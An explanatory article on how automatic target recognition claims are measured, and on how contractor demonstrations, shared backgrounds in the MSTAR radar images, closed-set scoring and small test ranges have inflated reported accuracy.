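# How Contractor Demonstrations and Controlled Test Ranges Inflated Target Recognition Claims

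## What a target recognition claim measures, and under what conditions

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects of military interest in sensor data, such as radar or infrared images, and classifies each one, for example as a tank, truck or missile launcher. Armed forces want it because surveillance aircraft collect more images than analysts can examine, and because a pilot or missile may have only seconds to pick out a vehicle. Devices that matched one image against another date from the early 1960s, as Dougherty recounts in *Automatic Target Recognition* (2005), a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. From the 1980s, the Tomahawk cruise missile used a scene matcher to correct its course. Finding and identifying vehicles on the ground has proved much harder. Since the 1970s, developers have reported high success rates at this task in demonstrations and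 on test ranges, but evaluators who later tried other conditions have often been unable to reproduce them. Readers therefore need to know what a reported success rate measures and under what conditions it was obtained.

### From image to label

Much of the evidence concerns synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. One picture may cover a square kilometre or more. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe the usual chain in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. A fast pre-screener scans the whole scene and cuts out "chips", patches of a few hundred square metres that might hold a target. A slower algorithm then decides whether each chip contains a target and, in many systems, which type. The pre-screener is set to report too much rather than too little. One such pre-screener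 produced 1,160 target-like chips from 100 target-free scenes collected by MSTAR, the US radar recognition program of 1995 to 1999. The chips showed small buildings, trees, bits of fence and the edges of woods.

The second algorithm decides by comparing the chip with stored knowledge of what targets look like. An object's pattern in the sensor data is its signature, and Dougherty distinguishes three ways of storing signatures. Some recognizers store a few measured features, such as length and width. Others store templates, which are sample signatures of each target at many headings. Templates were the most common method in 2005. Model-based recognizers store a geometric model of the vehicle and compute its expected signature at the current viewing angle. Neural networks, now the usual choice in research, learn from labelled training images and store what they learn in numerical weights.

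A recognizer that relies on measured signatures needs a reference database that covers many variations of each vehicle. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, lists what changes a vehicle's radar signature: its heading, turret position, open hatches and doors, fuel drums, tow cables, toolboxes, a canvas cover, a camouflage net, and another vehicle parked alongside. Measuring all of these in combination is hardly feasible. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, argued for model-based recognizers for this reason, since a recognizer that relies on measured signatures can handle only the situations in its database. They were defending the approach MSTAR had adopted, but the limit they describe is not in dispute. Dougherty also ties a recognizer's performance directly to the completeness of its database.

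### The basic measures

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the system reports. Testers estimate it by counting, so if the images contain 100 tanks and the software reports 80 of them, the estimate is 0.8. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a target, because distinguishing large vehicles from fields and trees is far easier than distinguishing particular large vehicles from others.

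False alarms are harder to express as a probability, because nobody can say how many separate chances a stretch of countryside offers to report a tank that is not there. Dudgeon gives this as the reason testers usually quote a false alarm rate, the number of wrong reports per square kilometre searched. Some evaluators do use a probability. Higdon's 2001 Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, divides the false alarms by the number of objects that could be mistaken for the target (confusers). The two figures can give very different impressions of the same trial. Suppose a recognizer searches 100 square kilometres containing 20 civilian trucks, calls 10 of the trucks tanks, and makes no other mistake. Its false alarm rate is 0.1 per square kilometre, which sounds low, but its false alarm probability for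 trucks is one half.

A false alarm rate per unit area also lets a user calculate how many false reports analysts will have to handle. In a worked example, Dougherty's panel assumed an aircraft that searches 4,000 square kilometres an hour. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, the aircraft would send its analysts 400 false reports every hour.

The identification rate is the share of detected targets that the recognizer labels with the right type. Because it leaves out the targets the system missed, it can overstate the system's performance. If the software detects 80 of 100 tanks and labels 72 of those correctly, the identification rate is 90 percent, although the system has correctly identified only 72 percent of the tanks. A developer can raise the rate by making the detector stricter, which removes the hard targets before the recognizer labels them. The Scientific Advisory Board's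 2005 figures for radar follow this pattern.

A confusion matrix sets out the labelling errors in full. Each row is a true type, each column a reported type, and each cell the percentage of objects of that true type that received that label. Higdon gives a made-up example for two military systems:

| True identity | Reported as A | Reported as B | Reported as other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
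| System B | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 95 |

The average for the two targets is 87.5 percent. If the scorer throws out the cases in which the recognizer answered "other", the score becomes 90 out of 95 for target A and 85 out of 95 for target B, and the average rises to about 92 percent with no change in the software. The bottom row records what happens to objects that are neither A nor B, so it exists only if the testers include such objects. Closed-set scoring, where every test object belongs to a type the recognizer was trained on, has no bottom row, so the results don't show that the recognizer calls five percent of outsiders B.

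Dudgeon also advises printing the counts behind each cell along with the percentage. The same percentage is less certain when it comes from fewer trials. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 90 percent has an interval of about 88 to 92 percent if it comes from 900 successes in 1,000 trials, but about 82 to 98 percent if it comes from 45 successes in 50.

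### Telling boys from girls by height

Detection probability and false alarm rate both depend on a threshold. The recognizer scores each candidate on how target-like it is and reports those above the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the false alarm rate at each detection probability.

The Scientific Advisory Board explained it in 2005 with schoolchildren. Boys are the targets, girls are the background, and the only measurement is height. The rule is to call every child above a certain height a boy. The board drew a bar chart of heights, moved the threshold down it, and noted the share of boys and of girls above each line. Three of the points are these:

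| Threshold | Boys above it (detections) | Girls above it (false alarms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 ft 3 in | 5% | 0% |
| 6 ft 1 in | 20% | 1% |
| Lowest line on the chart | 99% | 90% |

An ROC curve plots the percentage of girls caught at each threshold on the horizontal axis against the percentage of boys caught on the vertical axis. Picking children at random would catch equal shares of boys and girls, so guessing lies on the diagonal. A good measurement produces a curve well above that line. At the lowest threshold, the height rule does little better than guessing.

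Each row of the table would support a true headline, such as "Detects 99 percent of boys" at one setting of the rule or "Never mistakes a girl for a boy" at another. A reader couldn't tell from either headline that the rule is rather poor. The board wrote of detection and false alarm figures that "any performance claim that gives one without the other is meaningless."

Detection and false alarm rates together are still not enough to judge a method, because the choice of sample can improve both without any change to the method or error in the arithmetic. The board showed this with the same children. Suppose the boys all came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team. The rule is still height and the thresholds are the same, but more boys and fewer girls are now above each threshold, so the whole curve improves. The board gave no numbers for this variant, but as an invented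 example, if 60 percent of the basketball players and none of the gymnasts are taller than 6 ft 1 in, the middle row changes from 20 percent detection with 1 percent false alarms to 60 percent detection with none.

A tester can make recognition easier by choosing easy targets, such as large vehicles parked in the open, or an easy background, such as an empty field. This is why the board asked for a thorough description of test conditions alongside any curve, and why it treated an ROC curve as valid only for one system under one set of circumstances. Camouflage, bad weather or a more cluttered scene lowers the curve. Dudgeon notes another difficulty with curves drawn from real images. A recognizer often has several adjustable settings, and testers generally fix all but one to draw the curve.

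### Training, test and use

Three sets of conditions therefore matter in interpreting any score: those in which developers gathered the training data, those of the test, and those in which pilots or soldiers will use the system. Wise and colleagues describe a fundamental problem with almost any trained classifier, which is that the training data may not fully represent the task in the field. In the schoolchildren example, a teacher might pick the best height threshold at one school, check it on other pupils there, and then apply it at a school where the boys are two years younger. The threshold would do well in the check, but that result would be a poor guide to its accuracy at the second school.

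ATR specialists sort these operating conditions into three groups. Target conditions include a vehicle's exact variant, damage, open hatches and camouflage. Sensing conditions include noise and the depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal at which an airborne sensor looks at the ground. Environment conditions include terrain, nearby objects and deliberate deception. A developer can control many of these conditions on a test range, but in war the enemy determines most of the target conditions, as Dougherty notes. How closely field conditions match the available training data may ultimately determine performance.

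Dudgeon counts the recognition of known signatures against a uniform background among the problems that existing methods can solve. A developer who trains and tests on a range under such conditions may get an excellent score and report it accurately. The error is to read that score as a forecast for other conditions. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed separate terms for accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility, so that evaluators would have to consider how their test data related to the training data and to the conditions a system had modelled. They hoped this would ease what they described as a long-standing difficulty in producing test results that were meaningful to program managers and users.

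Evaluators who varied the conditions tended to test few combinations of them. According to Higdon, testers around 2001 commonly began with a baseline, such as a T-72 tank on grass with its turret forward, changed one factor, collected images, and restored that factor before changing the next. With three factors of two settings each, this covers four of eight possible conditions, and with ten factors it covers 11 of 1,024. The data would seldom if ever include a tank with its turret turned, under a net and beside a wall.

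The cases in the following sections show how closely developers and their sponsors let test conditions match training conditions, and what happened to the scores when someone tested the systems under different conditions.

### Who runs the trials, and for which decision

Who picks the conditions depends largely on the kind of trial. For developmental and operational testing, the table follows the Government Accountability Office audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

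| Trial | Who runs it | Decision it feeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor demonstration | The developer, often with a research sponsor | Whether to start or continue funding a development program |
| Developmental test | Contractors and government engineers | Whether the design is ready for initial production or deployment |
| Operational test | Government testers, with typical military users | Whether to go to full-rate production or deployment |

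A contractor demonstration is meant to show that a system works, and the people staging it usually choose the conditions in advance. Developmental testing is meant to find faults and check specifications. Controlled conditions are reasonable there because an engineer who changes everything at once learns little about what caused a failure. Only operational testing is designed to resemble combat, and the department has traditionally run it on units from the first small production batch, after it has begun buying the system.

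Optimism starts well before that. GAO reports that weapon programs regularly start from unrealistic business cases, including hopeful assumptions about how the system will do in testing. That finding covers weapons in general, but Dougherty made a similar point about ATR, finding it "natural for system developers to be overly enthusiastic" about performance. His panel wanted an independent body to certify recognizers before purchase. Dougherty worked for Raytheon, a defense contractor, so he was describing his own industry.

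Five official bodies appear repeatedly in the record. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research and sponsored MSTAR together with an Air Force laboratory. GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004, audits and investigates for Congress. The Defense Department's inspector general audits the department from within. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board says it has been the service's main external source of scientific advice since 1944.

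Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. The office reports to Congress every year and approves the operational test plans of all major acquisition programs, but its approval power does not cover a demonstration held before such a program exists. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and that the number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 within a year, partly because some tests had finished and some programs had ended. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit behind those figures, raises the question of whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee programs outside the major category, including those on the fast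 track for prototypes. By August 2026 the office had also taken its annual reports off its public website, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them, including those that had been public for years.

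## Familiar ranges: when the background gives the answer away

The easiest way to make a test resemble the training data is to collect both on the same ground. Suppose a crew collecting radar images parks a tank on one patch of a grass field and a truck on another, and an aircraft images both from every side. The grass around the truck happens to be wetter and sends back a stronger echo.

In radar, clutter is everything in a scene other than the target. The signal-to-clutter ratio, in decibels, is 20 × log₁₀(vehicle brightness ÷ clutter brightness). If a tank and a truck both have an average brightness of 0.50, and the ground has 0.10 around the tank and 0.14 around the truck, the ratios are about 14 and 11 decibels. A developer trains a neural network on half of the images, with labels that name the vehicle but do not mark its pixels. The rule "above 12.5 decibels, call it a tank" sorts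 all the images correctly without using the vehicle's shape. The network may not learn exactly that rule, but the rule is easier to find than the difference between two hulls in a grainy picture.

The developer then tests the network on the other half of the images. The tank is still on its dry patch, so the rule still works and the score is high. Holding images back can expose a network that has only memorized individual pictures, but not one that has learned a rule that is true of both halves. The score is a fair estimate of how the network would do on more images from that field with each vehicle on the same patch, and collecting more of them only makes the estimate more precise. When the tank drives onto the wet grass, its ratio drops to 11 decibels and the network labels it a truck. To find this out beforehand, the crew would have to park each vehicle on both patches or test on another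 field.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, describe the same problem with photographs. A network trained on a hundred pictures of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck in a meadow is likely to classify any vehicle on gravel as a tank.

### The MSTAR public images

Researchers have used the public MSTAR images as their main benchmark for more than 25 years. Sandia National Laboratories collected them in the 1990s with an airborne X-band radar (wavelength about three centimetres) that had a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The standard test has ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image is small and centred on one vehicle, so the recognizer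 does not have to find the vehicle. Researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that all the scenes are flat grassland. The backgrounds still differ, because the height, density and water content of the vegetation change how it reflects radar. Peng and colleagues add that the images of one vehicle type often share a single background. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint, that the collection details that might explain this link between ground and vehicle are not public. Outside researchers have therefore had to infer the link from the images.

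### An early warning

Schumacher and Rosenbach raised the problem in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR*, presented at a NATO symposium in 2004. The paper compared classification results on MSTAR with results on a British dataset from the defence company QinetiQ. According to Shaya, they found that several recognition methods reached high scores by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and they warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. Schumacher and Schiller published a similar warning at a radar conference the following year.

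Neural networks had the same weakness. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained one on MSTAR clutter alone, and it still identified the correct vehicle more than 40 percent of the time, about four times the rate of guessing.

### Hiding the vehicle

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a neural network on complete MSTAR images, including shifted copies. They then blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow (the dark strip behind it that the beam does not reach) or the clutter in every test image, using a published set of outlines called SARbake to identify the pixels in each region.

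| Visible in the test image | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Removing the clutter reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the vehicle, but results varied widely by vehicle type. With only the clutter visible, the network still named 97 percent of the ZIL-131 trucks and 70 percent of the BTR-70 carriers, but none of the T-62s or T-72s. Belloni and colleagues point to the correlation between training and test backgrounds to explain the BTR-70 result. They also suggest that the network may answer "ZIL" when it is unsure. If so, the 97 percent and part of the 23 percent average reflect a default answer.

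The network had also never seen a chip with a region blacked out, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar look of the images. Belloni and colleagues suspect this, since covering the shadow, which is already dark, reduced accuracy the least. They also suggest a legitimate reason why clutter may help recognition. Radar waves can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return, which leaves traces of the vehicle's structure in the surrounding pixels.

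Li and colleagues tried to put a figure on each region's share. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the vehicle (V), the shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and the result v is the network's score for the correct answer when only certain regions are visible. Noise fills the others. The clutter's share is

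φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to the regions already visible, and the weights average this gain over the six possible orders of uncovering the three regions. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. The network with the highest MSTAR test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also had the highest clutter share, so choosing a network by its test accuracy would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter.

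Li and colleagues also looked for the cue itself, and found that the signal-to-clutter ratio differed between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images, as in the tank and truck example above. They then rescaled the clutter so that every image had a random ratio within the same three-decibel band. This reduced the clutter's share of the networks' decisions but did not remove it. The larger networks still used the ground, apparently through its texture, so evening out the brightness only partly solves the problem.

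### Swapping the ground

Removing the background is an artificial test, because real vehicles always stand on some kind of ground. Peng and colleagues ran a more realistic one. They cut out each test vehicle with its shadow and pasted it onto other ground, taken from large MSTAR scenes recorded by the same radar. They tested six networks this way. They also retrained each network with their own method, which shows it every vehicle on both its original ground and blank or random-noise ground, and trains it to produce similar internal features for both. In the table, the scores on new ground are the original scores minus the losses they report.

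| Network | Original ground | Other real ground | Other real ground, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AConvNet | 97.9% | 50.3% | 97.1% |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 48.8% | 97.1% |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 41.7% | 96.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 23.4% | 90.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 33.2% | 94.1% |

On the original ground, the six networks' accuracy differed by only about two points. On other grass imaged by the same radar, the best network was right about half the time and the worst less than a quarter of the time. Even changing the brightness of the ground by three decibels (about 40 percent brighter or 30 percent dimmer) lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by 24 to 73 points.

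These losses are probably towards the high end, because Peng and colleagues trained without the usual rotated or noisy copies of the images, and a pasted vehicle has an edge around it that no real image has. Geng and colleagues found that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent after a similar swap.

The recovery after retraining is impressive, but it does not show how the networks would do on a new collection, because they were both trained and tested on cut-out vehicles. Three of them still lost between 17 and 22 points when the ground was brighter. The method also needs an outline of the vehicle in every training image. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes SlotSAR, a framework meant to separate vehicles from clutter without outlines.

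### How much of the score is the vehicle

None of this shows that networks cannot recognize the vehicles, since a network trained on complete images may use the background even if it could do without it. Finding out requires removing the background during training as well as testing, which Heiligers and Huizing did in 2018. They reported 97.2 percent from the vehicle alone, against 97.6 percent for a network on complete images, which suggests that very little of the score depends on the background.

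Their method may leak the answer. Peng and colleagues object that a user is unlikely to have a precise outline of a vehicle before identifying it. SARbake, for instance, derives its outlines from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, so an outline from the right model may itself reveal which vehicle it is.

Shaya's experiments close that leak by using a square of the same size for every image, which doesn't reveal the vehicle's shape. With everything outside a 64-pixel square set to zero, a modern network scored 98.5 percent on MSTAR, against 99.1 percent on the full 128-pixel chips. This control is imperfect too, because the square includes some grass as well as the vehicle. But the outlines have a different flaw and the two results agree closely, so most of the MSTAR score does survive when most of the background is removed.

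Shaya also ran the reverse test, blacking out the central 96 pixels in training and test to leave a frame 16 pixels wide. The network was still right 73.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 10 percent. This is much higher than Belloni's 23 percent because Shaya's network was trained on frames, so its score reflects how much information the ground contains rather than how much one ordinary network happened to use. The result is also hard to reconcile with the bouncing-wave explanation, because enlarging the blacked-out square from 64 to 96 pixels, which removes the ground nearest the vehicle, lowered accuracy only from 74.9 to 73.3 percent.

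So either the vehicle or the grass is enough for a good score on MSTAR. Shaya writes of the vehicle that "it is just not needed for one." A network that recognizes vehicles would score 99 percent, and one that mostly recognizes grass can come surprisingly close, so a buyer can't tell from the score alone which one a developer is offering.

### Newer images, same shortcut

Chinese researchers built ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set of radar images than MSTAR, to be a harder test. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, including a factory, a city area and woodland. Shaya repeated the experiments on it, using squares 80 pixels wide.

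| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Vehicle only | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

More scenes did not remove the shortcut, possibly in part because the makers' standard split assigns images to training and test at random. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring headings are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts such pairs on both sides. The same patch of ground can then appear in both training and test, however many patches there are.

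Another official split trains on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tests on the three cluttered ones. On this split, hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent, so the network had learned background cues from the training scenes that misled it in the new ones.

The ground can't be blamed for the whole collapse, though. The same network scored 96.8 percent on images held back from the training scenes, so it lost 74 points when the scene changed, and hiding the background recovered eight of them. The vehicle-only network lost about 64 points too. This may be partly because its squares still contained a good deal of ground. The typical vehicle in this set fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the area of the square. The vehicles themselves may also look different to the radar in cluttered surroundings. Shaya's experiments do not separate these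 possibilities.

Pretraining on radar images slightly increased reliance on the background. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched Shaya's other network on complete MSTAR images, at 99.1 percent. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2 percent, about six points more than the other network. Shaya suspects that this kind of pretraining teaches a network a great deal about terrain, but has not tested this.

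### The story of the tanks and the weather

Many people know this problem from a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs it had not seen, but then failed completely on a new batch. Eventually someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

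Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, gave the best-known early printed version of the tank story and called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, left that word out when he told the story again in a book the same year. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay that collects dozens of versions, found none that leads back to a report of the experiment. The versions differ in nearly every detail. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons. The tanks are Soviet in some versions and plywood in others, and the giveaway may be clouds, the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed.

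Researchers were training machines to find tanks at the time. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a two-level classifier that the pair had built at the electronics company Philco to find targets in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough on tanks for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. A 1962 Philco study had considered a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image, which would have made it difficult for a classifier to rely on sunny weather. Another declassified report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists tanks-versus-background experiments and an adaptive learning program among its figures. Nothing in these documents matches the ending of the tank story.

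The story most likely began with an objection from an audience member. In an email that appears in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone checked. The web essay suggests that the speaker was presenting Kanal and Randall's work and that listeners later repeated the objection as a finding, which is a plausible guess. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* adds that many people would have worked on such a project and none has come forward to correct the record.

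The essay also argues that a failure like this is unlikely today, and that biased data is a less serious problem than the story suggests. Developers now even out the brightness of images, train on altered copies and start from networks that have already learned from millions of photographs. MSTAR doesn't fit this argument well, because Shaya's network had all three safeguards and still scored 73.3 percent from the frame of grass. The essay's claim that networks facing new data usually get worse without becoming useless is better supported. Peng's networks did well above chance on unfamiliar grass, and so did Shaya's in new scenes, whereas the network in the story drops to chance.

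The essay also expects developers to catch such a fault with heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a network's answer. Heiligers and Huizing made heat maps for MSTAR and found that their network, which scored 97.6 percent, relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They published this in 2018, about twenty years after the images became public and fourteen years after Schumacher and Rosenbach's warning.

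## Known target lists and small search areas

The standard MSTAR test uses closed-set scoring, which makes it easy regardless of the grass backgrounds. Every test image shows a target on the recognizer's list, so the recognizer never has to reject an object. It can score well by forced choice, which means picking the closest match from the list whatever the image shows. On a real road, a forced-choice recognizer would label a school bus a tank or a troop carrier. The closed-set score doesn't measure this error because the test includes no objects outside the list.

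In most neural networks the forced choice happens in the last step. The network gives the image a score s for each type on its list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(type i) = e^s(i) ÷ [e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(10)]

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* that the ten probabilities always add up to one, which leaves nothing for "something else". Suppose a civilian lorry scores 5 for the ZIL-131 truck and 2 for each of the other nine types. The formula gives the ZIL-131 a probability of 69 percent. If the lorry resembled nothing on the list and the scores were −5 and −8, the ZIL-131 would still get 69 percent, because only the differences between scores matter. The formula discards the hint in the low raw scores that the lorry fitted none of the types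 well.

A developer can set a minimum score below which the recognizer reports "unknown". The choice of minimum is a compromise, because a high one also rejects real targets that look slightly unusual. If the test contains only listed types, "unknown" is always a wrong answer, so the option can lower the test result but never raise it.

### One tank for all tanks

A short target list can also hide differences between vehicles of the same type. In the standard MSTAR test, as Xiao and colleagues tabulate it, each of the ten types is represented by a single vehicle, which appears in both the training and test images. All 232 training images and all 196 test images of the T-72 show the tank with serial number 132. A network that scores 100 percent on T-72s has therefore recognized only that tank, seen from a slightly different angle than in training.

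Some early tests were stricter. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a recognizer that Lincoln Laboratory built for a DARPA project. The project aimed to let two image analysts and a supervisor report on a radar image within five minutes, a job that took seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty minutes. The team made templates from ten vehicles, one of each type, at 72 headings. They first ran the recognizer on the training images to check the code, expecting nearly perfect results. Then they tested it on six other vehicles from three of the ten types.

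At a resolution of 0.3 metres, the recognizer correctly identified a second T-72, which lacked the training tank's side skirts, in 247 of 251 images. It identified a third T-72, which had fuel drums on its rear, in 216 of 255 images (85 percent) and reported "unknown" for the other 39. A version forced to choose a target from its list would probably have scored higher by naming many of those 39 correctly, but it would also have labelled every lorry as one of the targets.

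Neural networks lose accuracy on unfamiliar vehicles too. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) reports MSTAR results separately for vehicles whose serial numbers were in the training data and for other vehicles of the same types. An ordinary network scored 90.5 percent on the familiar vehicles and 84.1 percent on the others. The best of four modified training methods raised these figures to 96.2 and 89.8 percent, leaving the gap unchanged. The ordinary network's overall score was 88.9 percent, which implies that about three quarters of the test images showed familiar vehicles. Testing it only on unfamiliar vehicles would have lowered the headline figure to 84.1 percent.

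### Which truck the testers bring

Novak and colleagues also included two confusers, a Humvee and an M35 army truck, which the recognizer should have labeled "unknown". The table shows the share of each vehicle's images that the recognizer labeled with a target's name instead, based on counts from their confusion matrices.

| Radar resolution | Humvee called a target | M35 called a target |
| --- | --- | --- |
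| 0.3 m | 57 of 244 (23%) | 4 of 255 (2%) |
| 0.5 m | 183 of 244 (75%) | 13 of 255 (5%) |
| 1.0 m | 222 of 244 (91%) | 80 of 255 (31%) |

At half-metre resolution, the recognizer rejected 95 percent of M35s but only 25 percent of Humvees, so a team testing with just one of them could have reported either figure as its confuser rejection rate. The recognizer labelled most of the remaining Humvees as M113 troop carriers. Two confusers are too few to show much about how a recognizer would handle the traffic it would meet, but published MSTAR tests did not use many more. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) tested rejection with the two standard confusers from earlier work and presented the addition of two new ones as an advance.

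The confusers also lowered the overall accuracy score. At half-metre resolution, the recognizer scored 84.1 percent over all the images, and 91.8 percent in the same table without the two confusers. Confusers made up a quarter of the images. If they had made up three quarters, with the same error rates, the score would have been about 68 percent. A single accuracy figure that includes confusers therefore depends on the proportion of confusers the testers chose.

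### Twelve targets and fifteen confusers

Dougherty's 2005 report for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board gives figures on confusers from outside evaluations of several developers' recognizers, using data those developers had not seen. The radar images had a resolution of 0.3 metres and showed 12 types of military target and 15 types of confuser. The conditions were much harder than those of the standard MSTAR test. They included three depression angles (10, 15 and 25 degrees), several backgrounds and partly hidden vehicles, as well as different individual vehicles and versions of one type, with turrets, doors and hatches in different positions.

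| Measure | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False alarms from clutter, per km² | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Detected targets given the right type | 85% | 95% |
| Non-targets labelled as targets | 50% | 10% |

The strict setting has the higher identification rate only because that rate ignores missed targets. When missed targets are included, the recognizers correctly identified about 77 percent of all targets at the sensitive setting and about 48 percent at the strict one.

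The 50 percent in the last row covers non-target objects in general. The rate for target-sized vehicles alone was 90 percent at the sensitive setting. The board warned against autonomous use, particularly where there are civilians or friendly forces, and added that most ATR development and testing does not explore the problem.

To see what a closed-set demonstration leaves out, suppose ten targets stand among ninety civilian vehicles of similar size, and the recognizer runs at the sensitive setting. Assume that the 90 percent rate applies to all ninety. The recognizer reports nine of the ten targets and also 81 of the civilian vehicles, which makes 90 alerts, of which nine are correct:

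share of correct alerts = (0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 90) = 9 ÷ 90 = 10 percent

A demonstration with only the ten targets would produce nine alerts, all on real targets. The developer could truthfully report 90 percent detection, 85 percent correct types and no false alarms among the vehicles. The first two figures would still be true with the ninety civilian vehicles present.

The ten percent is also exactly the share of targets among the hundred vehicles. Because the recognizer reports a target and a target-sized truck equally often, picking vehicles at random would work as well as following its alerts. On an ROC chart, this result would lie on the diagonal. The recognizer can still find vehicles in a landscape, but at this setting it cannot tell military vehicles from others.

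It may be too harsh to assume that all ninety non-target vehicles reach the recognizer. The board's rate applies to non-targets "presented to the algorithm", and an earlier screening step might remove some vehicles first. If screening removed half of the ninety, about 40 would still cause false alerts, and about 18 percent of the alerts would be correct. At the strict setting, there would be five correct alerts and, at the general rate of 10 percent, nine false ones from all ninety vehicles. The board gives no rate for target-sized vehicles at that setting, but the rate for them is probably higher.

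The board also wrote that training on examples of non-target vehicles, measured or simulated, was the surest way to reduce these errors. The 90 percent figure therefore reflects the recognizers of the time and their training data, and radar images of that resolution may well allow better results.

### Ten square kilometres or four thousand

Confusers cause false alarms wherever there is traffic. The number of false alarms from clutter also depends on how much ground the recognizer searches, and a test range is small. The table applies the board's two false alarm rates to a 10-square-kilometre range and to the board's illustrative search rate of 4,000 square kilometres an hour.

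| Setting | 10 km² range | One hour at 4,000 km² an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive (1 per km²) | 10 false alarms | 4,000 false alarms |
| Strict (0.02 per km²) | 0.2 false alarms | 80 false alarms |

On the range, an analyst could check ten false alarms in a few minutes. In the wide search at the same setting, the analyst would have less than a second per alarm. The strict setting allows 45 seconds for each, but it misses half the targets.

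A small range also makes a low false alarm rate hard to measure. If false alarms occur independently, a recognizer at the strict setting has an 82 percent chance (e^−0.2) of producing none on 10 square kilometres, and the developer could report a perfect result. But at the usual 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per square kilometre, or 1,200 false alarms an hour at the board's search rate.

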